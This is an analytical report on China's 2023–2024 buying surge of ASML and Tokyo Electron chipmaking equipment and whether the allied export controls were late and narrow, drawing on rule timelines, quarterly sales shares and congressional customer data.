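# China's 2023–2024 purchases of DUV chipmaking tools and the dispute over late and narrow allied export controls

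## The machines and the dates on which each rule took effect

In 2023 and 2024 Chinese chipmakers bought so much foreign equipment that China's share of quarterly sales reached nearly half at two of the largest suppliers, ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. The United States had restricted its own exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, arguing that advanced chips are used in weapons design, military AI and surveillance, and had asked both allies to do the same. Both did so in the summer of 2023. Critics say the Dutch and Japanese controls came too late and covered too little, which let Chinese fabs (chip factories) build capacity first. Defenders answer that much of the buying was delayed orders or equipment for older kinds of chip, that the sales were legal, and that the most important machines never reached China.

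### What the machines do

Lithography uses light to print a chip's pattern onto a silicon wafer. The machine shines light through a mask that carries the pattern of one layer, and a lens shrinks the image onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The fab develops the coating, etches the pattern into the material underneath, and repeats the process for each of the dozens of layers in a modern chip.

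Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 248 or 193 nanometres (nm). Dry DUV machines have air between the lens and the wafer, while immersion machines have water, which lets the lens focus light from a wider angle and so print finer lines. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, the most advanced kind, use 13.5 nm light, and none has gone to China.

The Dutch export order of June 2023, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023), uses a standard formula to separate dry machines from immersion machines. The finest feature a machine can print is 0.25 times the wavelength of its light, divided by the numerical aperture (a measure of the angle from which the lens focuses light). A good dry machine has an aperture of about 0.93, which gives 52 nm. An immersion machine reaches 1.35, which gives 36 nm. The order applies to DUV machines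 that can print 45 nm or less, so it covers immersion machines but not dry ones.

None of these figures is close to 7 nm, but neither are the parts of a "7 nm" chip. The number labels a node, a generation of chip process, and the densest wires at that node lie roughly 40 nm apart from centre to centre. One immersion exposure can manage about 80. Multiple patterning closes the gap by working on a single layer several times, and a common version goes like this:

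1. The fab prints lines 80 nm apart in one exposure.
2. It lays a thin film over them, covering tops and sides.
3. It etches the film off the flat surfaces, so that film remains only on the side walls.
4. It removes the original lines. Two thin walls now stand where each line stood, 40 nm apart.
5. It makes further exposures to cut the walls where the circuit needs gaps, and etches the result into the layer below.

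A fab can repeat steps 2 to 4 to halve the spacing again for the transistors' even denser fins. Alternatively, it can split one dense pattern across two or more masks and print them in turn, each shifted slightly from the last. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC made its first 7 nm chips in 2018 using only immersion machines, and Huawei's 7 nm phone chip of 2023 raised the question of whether China's fabs could do the same. Each added step takes time and money and can reduce yield by ruining a wafer.

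Multiple patterning also requires precise alignment, because each new exposure has to land within a nanometre or two of the previous one. Engineers call the alignment error overlay. Regulators therefore used overlay to rank immersion machines. ASML's NXT:2000i and its successors, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, have an overlay of 1.50 nm or less. The older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i fall between 1.50 and 2.40 nm. They are less precise but belong to the same family and can also do multiple patterning.

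Three of the five steps above use tools that deposit films and etch them away, and need no lithography machine. Tokyo Electron makes these tools, as well as equipment for coating wafers, developing the coating and cleaning, but it sells no lithography machines. People often describe the dispute as one about DUV, but it also concerns the tools used alongside DUV machines, which American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research make as well.

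### The rules in order

Export controls on these tools come in two main kinds. A country-wide control requires a licence to send an item to any buyer in a country. An end-user control restricts only sales to named companies or certain fabs. One example is the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of organisations to which exports need a licence. US controls can also cover goods made abroad if they contain more than a set share of controlled American parts (normally 25% for goods bound for China) or fall under a foreign direct product rule (FDPR), which extends the controls to foreign goods made with US technology.

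Secondary accounts differ on when the Dutch restriction began because it came in stages. The dates below for the Dutch, Japanese and US rules come from the governments' own texts and announcements. For logic chips, "advanced" means 16/14 nm and below.

| Rule | Announced | In effect | Days between | Machines covered | Buyers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch refusal to license EUV | About 2018 | About 2018 | Unknown | EUV | China |
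| US rule of October 2022 | 7 Oct 2022 | 7, 12 and 21 Oct 2022 | 0, 5 and 14 | Listed deposition tools; any item under US jurisdiction if it is for an advanced fab | All of China for the listed tools; otherwise advanced fabs |
| US–Dutch–Japanese understanding | Early 2023 | No legal force of its own | None | No published text | No published text |
| Japanese controls | 23 May 2023 | 23 July 2023 | 61 | 23 types of tool | Any buyer abroad |
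| Dutch order | 30 June 2023 | 1 Sept 2023 | 63 | NXT:2000i and later; EUV; some deposition tools | Any buyer outside the EU |
| US rule of October 2023 | 17 Oct 2023 | 17 Nov 2023 | 31 | Adds the NXT:1970i and 1980i, and more American tools | Advanced fabs only, for the two ASML models |
| Dutch extension | 6 Sept 2024 | 7 Sept 2024 | 1 | Adds the NXT:1970i and 1980i | Any buyer outside the EU |
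| US rules of December 2024 | 2 Dec 2024 | 31 Dec 2024 for equipment | 29 | Foreign tools made with US technology, or containing chips so made | All of China for the most advanced tools; listed companies for a wider set; 33 countries exempt |

The EUV date is the least certain. It comes from a news report that Chen, a moderator of the SemiWiki forum, reposted there. The report dates the Dutch restriction to 2018, under separate rules. ASML confirmed the restriction itself in June 2023.

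The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, released *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) in October 2022, and the rule took effect for equipment the same day. Goods already on the dock or on their way to a port of export could still leave under the old rules if they shipped before 7 November. The rule combined a country-wide control on listed tools with an end-use control on everything under US jurisdiction that an exporter knew would go to an advanced fab. It also barred "US persons", including American citizens and companies, from supporting such fabs without a licence, even with foreign equipment.

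The rule had no FDPR for chipmaking tools. Its two new FDPRs covered advanced computing chips and supercomputers, so a Dutch or Japanese machine with little American content could still go to an advanced Chinese fab, provided no US person helped. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) summarised comments on the rule a year later. Many companies and trade groups objected that the United States had acted alone and that foreign tools outside its control could undercut the policy. One commenter pointed out that no ally had placed similar end-use limits on its own nationals. The bureau replied that the security concern was too urgent to wait for a multilateral agreement.

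**Japan.** The United States asked the Japanese and Dutch governments for restrictions like its own, and Japan opened a draft for public comment on 31 March 2023, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune. Japan's trade ministry, METI, issued the final rules on 23 May and they took effect on 23 July, according to *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, a translation by the Washington think tank CSIS. That left 114 days between the draft's publication and the start of the licence requirement.

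Of the 23 types of tool on Japan's list, 11 are for deposition, only four for lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, and one each for annealing and inspection, according to the International Energy Agency's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors*. The list therefore directly affected Tokyo Electron's lines of business, though mostly tools for chips of 10–14 nm and below, according to Digitimes, a Taiwanese trade newspaper. The rules name no target country. Hogan Lovells' *Japan's New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect* explains that they give exporters a simpler procedure for 42 countries and territories, including South Korea and Taiwan.

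**The Netherlands, 2023.** The minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced the Dutch control to parliament on 8 March, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). The order appeared on 30 June, and from 1 September exporting the listed machines required a licence. ASML told the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that the Dutch authorities had issued the licences it needed to keep shipping the NXT:2000i and later models until the end of the year. It expected basically no licences for Chinese customers from 1 January 2024, as TMTPost's *ASML* (2023) reported. For a Chinese fab with a machine on order, the control therefore took practical effect on 1 January 2024, nearly ten months after the announcement.

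The Dutch government cut this period slightly short for some buyers. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), dated 1 January, disclosed that the government had recently revoked part of a licence to ship the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i in 2023, and that a small number of customers in China lost deliveries. Because the licence covered only 2023, the revocation can have stopped at most the last shipments of the year.

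Schreinemacher defended the notice period as time for companies to adapt, and the explanatory note to the order refers to a minimum period between publication and entry into force. The note also gives an estimate of 24 licence applications at first and 20 a year after that. These numbers can't be compared directly with ASML's sales, because one licence can cover several machines and several customers, as the revoked one did. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) states that the Dutch government did not control the company's other DUV systems. The NXT:1980i therefore needed no Dutch licence for another year.

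In October 2023, a US rule targeted this gap. For immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm, the Bureau of Industry and Security cut the permitted share of American parts to zero. Any such machine bound for advanced chip production now needed a US licence, even if a Dutch company had built it in the Netherlands. A fab making only mature chips could still buy the machine without a US licence, and the requirement would lapse if the exporting country put the item on its own control list. ASML understood the rule to apply to "a limited number of fabs in China" (*Statement regarding US government's export control regulations announcement*, 2023).

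**September 2024.** The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) applied that second limit, adding the 1.50–2.40 nm class to the Dutch list. It took effect the day after publication. On paper it went further than the American rule, because it required a licence for every buyer outside the EU, including mature fabs. It also moved the decision on advanced fabs from Washington to The Hague. In the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), the new minister, Reinette Klever, gave security as the reason. In its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024), ASML called the rule "a technical change" and kept its forecast. The ministry expected nine applications at first. Because the rule requires licences rather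 than banning sales, its effect depends on how many licences the Dutch refused.

According to the explanatory note, the one-day interval was meant to spare the industry harm. The government had also cited companies' needs to justify the 63-day interval in 2023, which seems inconsistent, but the circumstances differed. In 2024 ASML was exchanging an American licence for a Dutch one and had reason to want the change quickly.

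In **December 2024**, two years after its first rule, the United States added the foreign direct product rules (FDPRs) it had left out. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that Chinese entities of concern had kept buying equipment made outside the United States with American technology. One new FDPR is country-wide and covers the most advanced tools. Another covers a much wider range of tools, but only for companies with a particular designation on the Entity List. Both rules reach far because a foreign tool can qualify if it contains a chip made on American equipment, and the bureau presumes that practically every chip is made that way.

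The Bureau of Industry and Security then exempted 33 countries, reasoning that their governments have the legal power to control the key tools themselves. *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* lists these countries, which include Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea or Taiwan. A Dutch company would still need an American licence to ship a machine of the NXT:1980i class to one of the marked companies from certain third countries. Machines shipped from the Netherlands or Japan were still governed by the Dutch and Japanese lists, and the Dutch government replaced its list again from 1 April 2025 (Staatscourant, 2025).

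### Late and narrow

Critics who say the allied controls came late count from the first American rule, of 7 October 2022. Japan's controls took effect 289 days after that date, and the Dutch licence requirement took effect after 329 days. ASML's 2023 licences for its best immersion machines ran out after 451 days. A public draft in Japan and a letter to parliament in the Netherlands gave buyers ample warning, so they had the opportunity to buy early. Determining whether they did requires both order and delivery dates. An order that ASML filled in 2023 is poor evidence of a rush if the buyer placed it in 2021, before any of these rules existed.

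Critics call the rules narrow because of the machines that stayed on sale. Until September 2024 a Chinese fab could buy an NXT:1980i without any licence if it made only mature chips, and dry DUV machines stayed off the Dutch list for the whole period. The governments intended this, since they wanted to stop advanced production and leave ordinary trade alone. The criticism has merit if the permitted machines went to companies that also make advanced chips, or if fabs used them to make such chips.

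## Sales and trade records: how much China bought, and when

Sales to China surged in the months before each allied control took effect, as would be expected if buyers used their advance notice. But the surge continued well past the first deadlines, and American toolmakers had one too, although their own rule had come with almost no notice.

### China's share by quarter

ASML publishes a quarterly regional breakdown of its system sales, which exclude service and upgrades. China's share rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, according to Caixin's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026). The market research firm Counterpoint Research gives 39% for the fourth quarter of 2023, and ICT Business' *ASML Expects Significant Sales Drop in China* gives 47% for the third quarter of 2024.

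| Quarter | China's share of ASML's system sales | Dutch rules at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar 2023 | 8% | Minister announces a control |
| Apr–Jun 2023 | 24% | Order published on the last day |
| Jul–Sep 2023 | 46% | Licence needed from September; ASML has licences to the end of the year |
| Oct–Dec 2023 | 39% | Last quarter for the NXT:2000i and later models |
| Jan–Mar 2024 | 49% | Those models no longer on sale to China |
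| Apr–Jun 2024 | 49% | No change |
| Jul–Sep 2024 | 47% | NXT:1970i and 1980i need a licence from September |
| Oct–Dec 2024 | 27% | No change |

China accounted for 24% of Tokyo Electron's total revenue in July–September 2022 and 43% a year later, Fortune (2023) reported. The share was 39.3% in April–June 2023, the last full quarter before Japan's controls began, and nearly 50% in the same quarter of 2024. It peaked almost a year after Japan's licence requirement took effect. Fortune reported in 2023 that Tokyo Electron was finding the effect of the controls smaller than expected because Chinese demand for less advanced equipment had grown so much.

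### Years, machines and customs data

China's share of sales was "nearly half" in single quarters but not in any full year. China accounted for 29% of ASML's system sales in 2023 and 41% in 2024. Its share of ASML's total revenue, which includes service, was lower, at 26.3% in 2023 (from ASML's annual report, as quoted by TechPowerUp) and 36% in 2024. China's share of Tokyo Electron's revenue rose from 23% in the year to March 2023 to 44% in the year to March 2024.

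Published accounts often mix up different measures of China's share of ASML's sales. The investor news service GuruFocus reported that China accounted for nearly half of ASML's total revenue in 2024, which is more than ten percentage points too high. Caixin's timeline lists China's share as 29% for 2023 and 36% for 2024, but the first figure is a share of system sales and the second a share of total revenue. The increase therefore looks like seven points, but it was about ten or twelve when both years are measured the same way.

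The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party obtained sales data from the five largest toolmakers: ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Its report includes China's share of ASML's lithography machine sales, measured in units.

| China's share of ASML's sales | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All systems, by value | about 15% | 29% | 41% |
| All lithography machines, by number | 29% | 44% | 59% |
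| Immersion DUV, by number | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry DUV, by number | 36% | 52% | 64% |

China's share is higher by number of machines than by value because all the EUV systems, the most expensive machines, went to other buyers. EUV systems brought in €8.3 billion in 2024, ASML told investors on its results call. China bought about two thirds of everything else by value, which is close to its share in the committee's unit counts.

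Chinese customs data show the same pattern. In November 2023, weeks before ASML's licences for its best immersion machines ran out, the value of lithography equipment imported from the Netherlands was 1,050% higher than a year before, according to a South China Morning Post report that the electronics news site Evertiq cites. The percentage needs some caution because ASML was delivering few machines to China in late 2022, so the starting point was low. A single machine also costs tens of millions of euros, so a handful of deliveries can greatly change one month's total.

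### How much of the rise was Chinese buying

China's share rose in 2024 both because Chinese fabs bought more and because everyone else bought less. The totals below come from ASML's *Financial statements US GAAP Q4 2024*, split between China and everyone else using the 29% and 41% shares.

| € billion | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All system sales | 21.9 | 21.8 | −0.2 |
| China | 6.4 | 8.9 | +2.6 |
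| Everywhere else | 15.6 | 12.8 | −2.7 |

If sales outside China had stayed at €15.6 billion, China's €8.9 billion would have been 36% of the total instead of 41%. Extra Chinese purchases therefore account for about seven points of the 12-point rise, and weaker sales to other customers account for about five.

A 9% fall in EUV sales, or roughly €0.8 billion, explains only part of that weakness. Most of the remaining €1.9 billion decline must have come from lower DUV sales outside China, because ASML's total DUV sales grew 4%.

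ASML's revenue from shipments to China tripled in 2023, according to Counterpoint Research, from about €2.1 billion to €6.4 billion. Sales to the rest of the world also grew that year, so China's share rose entirely because China bought more.

The slump elsewhere mattered more for Tokyo Electron. Its revenue fell from about ¥2.21 trillion to ¥1.83 trillion in the year to March 2024. The 23% and 44% shares imply that sales to China rose from about ¥0.51 trillion to ¥0.81 trillion, while sales to everyone else fell from ¥1.70 trillion to ¥1.02 trillion. If sales elsewhere had held steady, China's share would have reached 32%, so higher sales to China explain nine points of the 21-point rise and lower sales to other customers explain the remaining 12.

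The percentages therefore exaggerate the surge, but Chinese purchases still grew sharply in 2024, by nearly 60% at Tokyo Electron and by about 40% at ASML, where they had already tripled in 2023.

### Early buying or late delivery

Critics attribute the growth to pull-forward, or buying earlier than planned because a restriction is expected. In the Centre for European Reform's *China’s soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, the economist Sander Tordoir attributed the jump in Dutch exports to a Chinese buying spree "before the drawbridge gets pulled up". He cited ASML's quarterly results and noted that the machines are expensive enough to move the national trade statistics.

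ASML's explanation is backfill, meaning that it delivered older orders that had gone unfilled. In its 2023 annual report, ASML wrote that Chinese customers had received significantly fewer systems than they ordered in the previous two years because worldwide demand exceeded supply. When other customers delayed their purchases in 2023, ASML filled the Chinese orders, which it described as being for mature and "mid-critical" nodes.

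The two explanations are compatible, because a customer can order early out of fear and still wait two years for the machine. The order dates therefore matter, and ASML's accounts of them differ slightly. The annual report implies that the orders came in 2021 and 2022. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, attributed the strong 2023 sales to orders received at the end of 2022, according to TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm. Orders placed that late could easily have been a reaction to the US rule of October 2022. Fear of controls may also have motivated the 2021 orders, since the US had put SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, on the Entity List in December 2020.

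ASML had €39 billion of unfilled orders worldwide at the end of 2023 (ASML, 2024). That total is not broken down by country and order date, so outsiders have to use indirect evidence to work out how much China ordered and when.

Counterpoint Research put delivery times at 12 to 18 months or more. Machines that arrived in July–September 2023, when China's share first jumped, were therefore ordered between January and September 2022, before the American rule and well before the Dutch announcement, which supports ASML's account. Machines that arrived in the first half of 2024 were ordered between mid-2022 and mid-2023. By the end of that period, Chinese fabs had seen the American rule and knew that Washington was pressing its allies to follow. The 2024 deliveries are thus more likely than those of 2023 to reflect orders placed early to get ahead of the controls, although most commentary at the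 time was about 2023. The estimate is rough, because one customer's postponement can let another receive a machine early.

The size of ASML's backlog also helps show how much of the increase could have come from old orders. TrendForce reported that ASML had been filling less than 50% of orders, in China and worldwide. If ASML had filled exactly half of its Chinese orders in 2021 and 2022, delivering about €2.1 billion of machines each year, it would have had a Chinese backlog of about €4.2 billion, which matches the whole increase in 2023. But in 2023 and 2024 together, China bought about €11 billion more than it would have at the 2022 rate. Old orders could explain all of that only if ASML had filled just 28% of its Chinese orders in 2021 and 2022. This is possible, since "less than 50%" sets no lower limit, but new orders seem likely to have made up a good part of the 2024 sales.

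ASML's forecasts also suggest that new orders kept coming, since a company working through old orders should be able to see when they will run out. In January 2024 ASML expected export restrictions to reduce its sales in China by 10–15% that year, the Chinese technology news site TechNode (2024) reported, but sales there rose by 40%. ASML may well have lost some sales to the restrictions, but demand for the machines it could still ship more than made up for them. For 2025 the company expected China to account for slightly over 25% of system sales, and the actual share was 33%.

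Dry DUV machines offer a useful comparison because the Dutch never put them on the control list. If Chinese fabs had only been buying to beat the Dutch deadlines, their immersion purchases should have surged while their dry purchases stayed flat. Between 2022 and 2023, China's share of immersion machines rose by 19 points and its share of dry machines by 16, a small difference for the year when the best immersion machines were about to become unavailable. In 2024 the gap widened, to 25 points against 12. By then the United States had restricted the older immersion models for advanced fabs, and a Dutch control on them was an obvious next step. This again makes 2024 the more suspicious year. Shares are weaker evidence than order dates would be, because they also depend on what other countries bought, and because a fab that feared a much wider ban would stock up on dry machines too.

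China's share then fell from 47% to 27% in the quarter after the Netherlands extended its controls in September 2024, but was back at 42% a year later. The fall looks like the end of a rush to buy, but no new Dutch deadline explains the later rise.

Knowing each machine's order date, model, delivery month and first date of use in the fab would settle most of this. ASML would be proved right if the orders were old and the machines went straight into production, and Tordoir if the orders clustered after October 2022, were concentrated on the models about to be restricted, and were followed by months in storage.

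### The American toolmakers

The five toolmakers together earned $38 billion from China in 2024, according to the House Select Committee. That was 39% of their worldwide revenue and 66% more than in 2022. The committee used each company's fiscal year, so "2024" covers different months for different firms.

This total includes ASML and Tokyo Electron, but the committee also gave separate figures for Lam Research, an American company. In 2023, Lam earned $1.7 billion from Chinese companies that were on US restricted lists by February 2025, which was 39% of its China revenue. In 2024, it earned $3.7 billion from them, or 59%. Lam's total China revenue must therefore have risen from about $4.4 billion to $6.3 billion, an increase of more than 40%. Its worldwide revenue fell over the same period, so China's share of Lam's revenue rose from roughly 26% to 42%.

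Lam could not exploit the delay in allied controls, because the American rule had bound it since October 2022. Its sales still followed nearly the same path as those of Tokyo Electron, which sells many of the same kinds of tool, so allied delay can't have been the main cause of the surge. The growth was in equipment that the American rule still permitted, and Japanese and Dutch companies could still have sold similar equipment even if both countries had acted on the same day as Washington.

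Critics can fairly reply that Lam is a poor stand-in for ASML, because no American company makes lithography machines. They can also reply that a fab needs a complete set of tools. If ASML had stopped shipping immersion machines in 2022, some Chinese fabs might have had no use for Lam's etchers, so part of Lam's growth could be a result of Dutch delay. Chinese buyers may also have been rushing to buy before further American rules, which would make Lam's surge pull-forward too, though not caused by the allies.

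The delay in allied controls can only have added sales that an earlier rule would have blocked, chiefly ASML's best immersion machines up to the end of 2023 and the listed Japanese tools up to July 2023. Total sales figures are too broad to isolate these sales. Allied companies also sold much more than American ones to companies on US restricted lists, but that reflects the scope of the allied rules more than their timing.

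### Installed or stored

Sales figures don't show whether a machine is running or still in its crate. ASML bases its regional shares on where it ships, according to *ASML Q3 2025 slides*, so China's share includes sales to foreign-owned fabs there. The shares also don't show which chips a machine makes or whether it stayed in the fab that bought it.

Later sales are a partial test of stockpiling, because a fab that buys two years' worth of equipment in advance should buy much less afterwards. But China's spending on chipmaking equipment, from foreign and Chinese suppliers together, held steady at $49.3 billion in 2025, according to figures from the industry association SEMI, reported by Nikkei Asia and cited in *历史首次，日本五大芯片制造设备制造商对华销售额下降10%* (齐, 2026). This counts against a very large stockpile of equipment in general. It is weaker evidence about immersion machines, which Chinese suppliers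 can't yet replace and which fabs have the most reason to hoard.

### The decline since 2024

TrendForce (2026) reported that China accounted for 33% of ASML's system sales in 2025 and 19% of its sales in the first quarter of 2026, down eight percentage points from a year earlier. If the 19% is also a share of system sales, ASML's figures (ASML, 2026) imply that China bought about €1.2 billion of systems that quarter, compared with €2.2 billion in the last quarter of 2023. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the company still expected China to provide about 20% of its total sales for the year.

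As in 2024, the percentage exaggerates the change. ASML expects total sales of €44–45 billion in 2026 because investment in AI has raised demand from other customers, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). China's expected share, a fifth, would be about €9 billion, compared with about €10 billion, or 36% of total revenue, in 2024. Its spending would therefore fall by only about an eighth from 2024, while its share would fall by almost half.

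ASML has described the fall as a return to normal after a period of catching up. According to heise online's *Lithography systems*, it had "underserved" China before 2022 and so built up a large backlog. Dassen rejected stockpiling as the explanation, GuruFocus reported. The decline fits both explanations, since sales drop when a backlog runs out and also when a buyer has stocked up. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said in October 2026 that Chinese demand for equipment remained strong and that new fabs would support it in 2027 and beyond, which would be surprising if Chinese buyers held large stocks of unused tools.

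China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales was 27% in January–March 2026, seven points lower than a year earlier and far below its peak of nearly 50%. The amount sold to China has fallen as well. Wang (2026) reported in *China's chip-equipment push starts to weigh on Japanese suppliers* that five large Japanese toolmakers sold 12% less to China in the year to March 2026. The combined drop was nearly 20% for Tokyo Electron and the two others that make wafer-processing tools.

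Chinese competitors are a large part of the reason. By value, they supplied 21% of the wafer-processing equipment China bought in 2025, up from 10% in 2021, according to the Japanese research firm MIR. This affects Tokyo Electron more than ASML, because Chinese companies have made much more progress in etching, deposition and cleaning than in lithography. Tokyo Electron can afford the loss for now because it forecast an 87% rise in operating profit from AI demand, according to Reuters' *Tokyo Electron sees robust profit growth amid jitters over AI returns* (2026).

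Lam's share has been less steady. It was 43% in the quarter to September 2025, 26% in the quarter to June 2026 and 35% in the next quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026). Swings this large are a reason not to read too much into any single quarter of 2023 or 2024.

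## Customer and licence records: who could still buy what

Whether the allied controls were too narrow depends on who bought the machines that stayed on sale. Toolmakers' public accounts rarely name Chinese customers, but in October 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP released a report based on customer records from ASML, Tokyo Electron and three American toolmakers. In 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron sold $4.2 billion of equipment to Chinese companies that were already on a US restricted list, more than five times what the three American toolmakers together sold to those companies.

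### How the committee counted

The committee investigated for 11 months and obtained data for fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and the first part of 2025. All five companies cooperated, and each had a chance to discuss the findings about it. The committee assumed their figures were accurate. Outsiders can't check the sales and licence figures because they come mostly from unpublished documents. The committee argues for tighter controls throughout the report. It does not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law, and it did not look for illegal sales.

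The committee called a company "restricted" if it, or a company it was known to be affiliated with, was on at least one of three US lists:

- the Commerce Department's Entity List
- a Treasury list, which bars Americans from certain investments in the company
- a Pentagon list of companies with ties to China's military.

Unlike the Pentagon's list, the Entity List restricts exports. The memory chipmaker CXMT was on the Pentagon's list but not the Entity List when the committee wrote. An American company could therefore sell to some "restricted" buyers without a licence, unless the equipment was for an advanced fab.

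The dollar amounts are approximate. The committee converted euros at $1.14, above the 2024 average of about $1.08, which makes ASML's sales look about 5% larger than they were. The committee's 2024 figures for Tokyo Electron match that company's accounts for the year to March 2024, so they mostly cover sales made in 2023.

### The switch to an older model

The committee found that Chinese orders for ASML's NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the better NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero. The 2023 Dutch controls had stopped sales of the newer machines, and Chinese fabs bought the older model instead. China's share of ASML's immersion sales also rose sharply over the same period, so the added NXT:1980i orders almost certainly outnumbered the lost orders for newer machines.

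The committee's figures are strong evidence that the 2023 rule was narrow, because buyers could switch to another machine capable of multiple patterning. If the figures refer to new orders rather than deliveries, they also weaken ASML's explanation that it was working through a backlog, at least for 2024.

The NXT:1980i is also suited to mature 28 nm chips, so the buyers had an ordinary use for it. According to the committee, the purchases were "purportedly" for mature fabs, and China "could be diverting" the machines to advanced production. The committee did not identify any machine that had been diverted. The order data therefore show that Chinese fabs could still buy capable machines in large numbers, but not that they misused them.

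### Sales to restricted companies

The committee counted sales to restricted companies in two ways, the narrower of which includes only companies already restricted at the time of sale. By that measure, 2024 sales were $2.98 billion for ASML, $1.23 billion for Tokyo Electron and $786 million for Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together. Between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron's combined sales to such companies more than tripled, while the three American companies' sales fell by 56%.

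Some of that increase reflects the growth of the Chinese market. As a share of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's revenue from China, sales to restricted companies grew by half rather than tripling. Still, American sales to these buyers shrank while allied sales grew, which is what critics would expect if allied rules left a gap.

The wider count includes every company that was restricted by February 2025, even if the United States listed it after the sale. Including these later listings changes the comparison substantially. The figures below leave out Applied Materials, which supplied its data on a different basis.

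| Share of worldwide revenue in 2024 | ASML and Tokyo Electron | Lam and KLA |
|---|---|---|
| From companies restricted at the time of sale | 9% | 2% |
| From companies restricted by February 2025 | 19% | 20% |

American toolmakers depended on these customers as much as allied toolmakers did. They made most of their sales to these customers before the United States listed them. There is therefore a gap between American and allied companies, but much of the equipment reached companies of concern because the United States itself was late to list them.

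The narrower count also lowers the estimate of what closer alignment could have achieved. The $4.2 billion that ASML and Tokyo Electron earned from already restricted companies was about 11% of the $38 billion that all five toolmakers earned from China in 2024. If the Netherlands and Japan had copied the American lists and refused every licence, nearly nine tenths of the trade could have continued.

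Early figures for 2025 suggest that allied sales to restricted companies fell after the United States added several large customers to its lists in December 2024. Those sales remained above their 2022 level. The data run only to March and April, too short a period to show whether the decline will last.

### Unlisted affiliates

A company that shares an owner with one on the Entity List can remain free to buy. One state-owned investment company owns the Shenzhen chipmakers PXW, SwaySure and Pengxinxu, all of which the committee links to Huawei, as well as the Chinese toolmaker SiCarrier. The United States restricted PXW in December 2022 but did not restrict SwaySure and Pengxinxu until December 2024.

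In the two years between, an American toolmaker needed a licence to sell to PXW but not to its sister companies, unless it knew the equipment was for advanced chips. SwaySure and Pengxinxu were among the 30 largest Chinese customers of each of the five toolmakers over 2022–2024. PXW was among the 30 largest only at ASML and Tokyo Electron.

CXMT has a sister company, CXJD, which was on none of the three lists when the committee wrote. CXMT was a customer of four of the five toolmakers, and CXJD was a customer of all five. The committee argues that the two companies support each other's work.

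In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by a listed company, but that November it suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China. Even in force, the rule would not have extended PXW's restrictions to SwaySure, another Shenzhen company. It covers a listed company's subsidiaries, and PXW does not own SwaySure; both belong to the same unlisted parent.

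Lam's sales show how quickly business can move to companies that are not yet listed. Between 2023 and 2024, its sales to already restricted companies fell by about $900 million, while its sales to all companies restricted by February 2025 rose by $2 billion. The committee concluded that Lam "may have" redirected sales to substitutes. The committee's percentages imply that sales to companies the United States listed only later rose from roughly $0.4 billion to $3.3 billion, a larger change than the committee describes.

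These figures don't show that Lam planned the change, because the later-listed companies were buying from every toolmaker and a new fab has to buy most of its equipment at once. Sales at Japan's Tokyo Electron moved in the same direction, although it had much less reason to avoid listed customers. About 30% of its 2024 revenue from China came from companies that the United States later restricted, compared with about 52% for Lam, an American company.

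### Servicing

Export controls on new machines do not affect those already in China. China bought 59% of the 418 lithography machines ASML sold in 2024, or nearly 250, on top of those it bought in earlier years. These machines need spare parts, repairs and regular adjustment, and fabs rely on the manufacturer for much of this work. Limits on servicing can therefore affect machines that fabs bought before the controls began.

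The United States bans unlicensed support for advanced Chinese fabs, including servicing. According to the committee, no ally had a comparable measure covering all tools and services for restricted companies. So a Dutch engineer could do work that an American colleague could not, as long as the parts needed no American licence.

ASML, which has a repair centre in Beijing, applied in 2023 and 2024 for US licences to send items to the Huawei-linked chipmakers SwaySure and SiEn, and to its own repair subsidiaries in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security had approved none of these applications when the committee reviewed them. The committee took the applications as a sign that ASML was doing its best to keep the chipmakers' fabs running. They are equally a sign that ASML asked permission where it thought it needed to, and they don't show how much servicing it did from the Netherlands, where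 it usually needed no US licence.

The committee wanted servicing restricted but accepted that the United States might license work needed to protect the integrity of a controlled item, including some lithography machines. It also suggested exempting existing mature fabs that pose no major security risk, to avoid disrupting supplies of ordinary chips.

### Why the allies did less

Dutch and Japanese export law differs from American law, and Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston of CSIS argued in 2025 that allied governments lack some of the legal powers the United States uses. The United States can name individual companies in its rules, regulate what Americans do abroad and control foreign products made with American technology. A government whose law mainly controls listed goods can't do all of this by ministerial order.

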